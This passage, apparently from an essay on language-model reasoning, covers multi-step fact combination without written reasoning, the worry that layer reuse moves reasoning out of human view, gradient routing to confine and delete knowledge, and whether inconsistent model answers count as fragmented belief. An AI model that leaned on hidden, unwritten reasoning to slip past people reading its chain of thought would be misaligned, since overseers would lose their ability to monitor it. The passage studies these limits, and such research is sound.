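| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and some of the facts may have appeared together in training. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the whole chain of facts before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a broader set of tests, also concludes that Astra can do substantial reasoning without writing it out. It estimates that Astra can probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

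Some of this may come from Astra reusing its layers, the fix that worked in Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, though we can't tell from outside how much the reuse contributes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the worry that reusing layers means more of the reasoning happens where people can't read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the alarm undue and said that the company had limited how far Astra uses the technique. Raschka adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger would also increase the computation people can't read.

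All these tests make it easier to combine facts because each question contains cues for both facts needed for the answer. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" cues both, as "How does a pod talk?" did for the children who had heard about dolphins. A model that answers such a question might never notice the connection without being asked.

### Confining knowledge to part of a network

Training on any document can change any of a model's parameters, so separate documents don't produce separate parts inside the model. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts these changes. In the version used in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the designer adds extra parameters, steers what the model learns from certain material into them, and then removes them. Cloud and colleagues' experiment with trial-and-error learning used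 a 273,000-parameter model in a five-by-five grid world. The 2026 paper applied the method to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several versions of the technique with filtering, which leaves the unwanted documents out of training. The paper's own version did best at removing the target knowledge while keeping the rest, including knowledge close to biology. Cloud and colleagues' version needed a full course of training to reach about the level that a model trained on loosely filtered documents reached after a fifth of the course.

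A model can still combine a premise confined in this way with its other premises while the extra parameters are in place, because it can use them and the rest of the network together to answer a question. Once the designer removes those parameters, the model lacks the premise, much as if nobody had supplied it. The 2026 work on gradient routing mentions that Roland and colleagues trained several modules on a shared core. Such modules could produce something like Ines's two compartments if a designer attached one for judging papers and another for keeping records, but never both at once, and if the shared core contained nothing that completes a minimal premise set.

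Never giving a model a premise is safer than separating it from the others, because no question, written reasoning step or better training method can then bring it back. But the designer has to leave out enough premises that the remaining ones don't imply the conclusion. For example, if the designer deleted only the distance between City 50337 and Sydney, the model could still identify the city from thousands of other distances.

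### Are a model's inconsistent answers fragmented belief?

Shi's fine-tuned models fit Egan's description of fragmented minds, which can use a piece of information for some purposes but not for others. The models could use the new fact to answer "Which country is she a citizen of?", but often relied on the old one when answering the question about the head of state. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a similar limit, in which models trained on a fact can retrieve it only when the request takes the form used in that training. Both results could easily be entered in an access table, with the forms of question as elicitation conditions.

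Whether the entries would be *beliefs* is a separate question. Philosophers have mostly asked whether language models believe anything, and seem to have written little about whether any beliefs they have are fragmented. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have beliefs inconclusive. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cautiously argues that they do, because everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as knowledge and belief to them. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether requirements of coherence apply to models at all. If they don't, a model that contradicts itself isn't violating them.

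The simplest objection to calling models fragmented is that they have no opinions stable enough to be divided. Downes quotes the complaint that they "change their answers" and don't consistently remember what they committed to earlier. This is a fair objection to treating every contradiction as fragmentation. Lewis pointed the same way every time he was on Nassau Street, unlike a model that gives different answers to the same question in the same circumstances. But the objection doesn't apply to Shi's results, where the answers varied with the kind of question.

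Contradictions may also come from the training documents, whose many authors disagree. But that doesn't explain why a particular question brings up one view and not another, or why a model fails to combine invented facts that don't conflict.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but refuses a bet on it at two to one. A £1 stake that wins £2 would gain £0.80 on average (0.6 × £2 − 0.4 × £1), so the refusal looks incoherent. Such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the different answers could sometimes be read as the same underlying estimate reported on mismatched scales.

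The same work raises the question of whether the believer is the trained model, one conversation with it, or a character the model is playing. If each conversation counts as a separate believer, a contradiction between two conversations is an ordinary disagreement, and only a contradiction within one conversation could be a sign of fragmented belief.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, warn that methods for reading belief-like states off a network's internals are too fragile to rely on without careful tests of behaviour in many contexts. Shi tested behaviour as well as internal states, and found that replacing one internal state let the models use the new fact in the second step. This suggests that the models failed to pass a result from one step to the next, which is closer to a limit on processing than to two separate bodies of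 belief.
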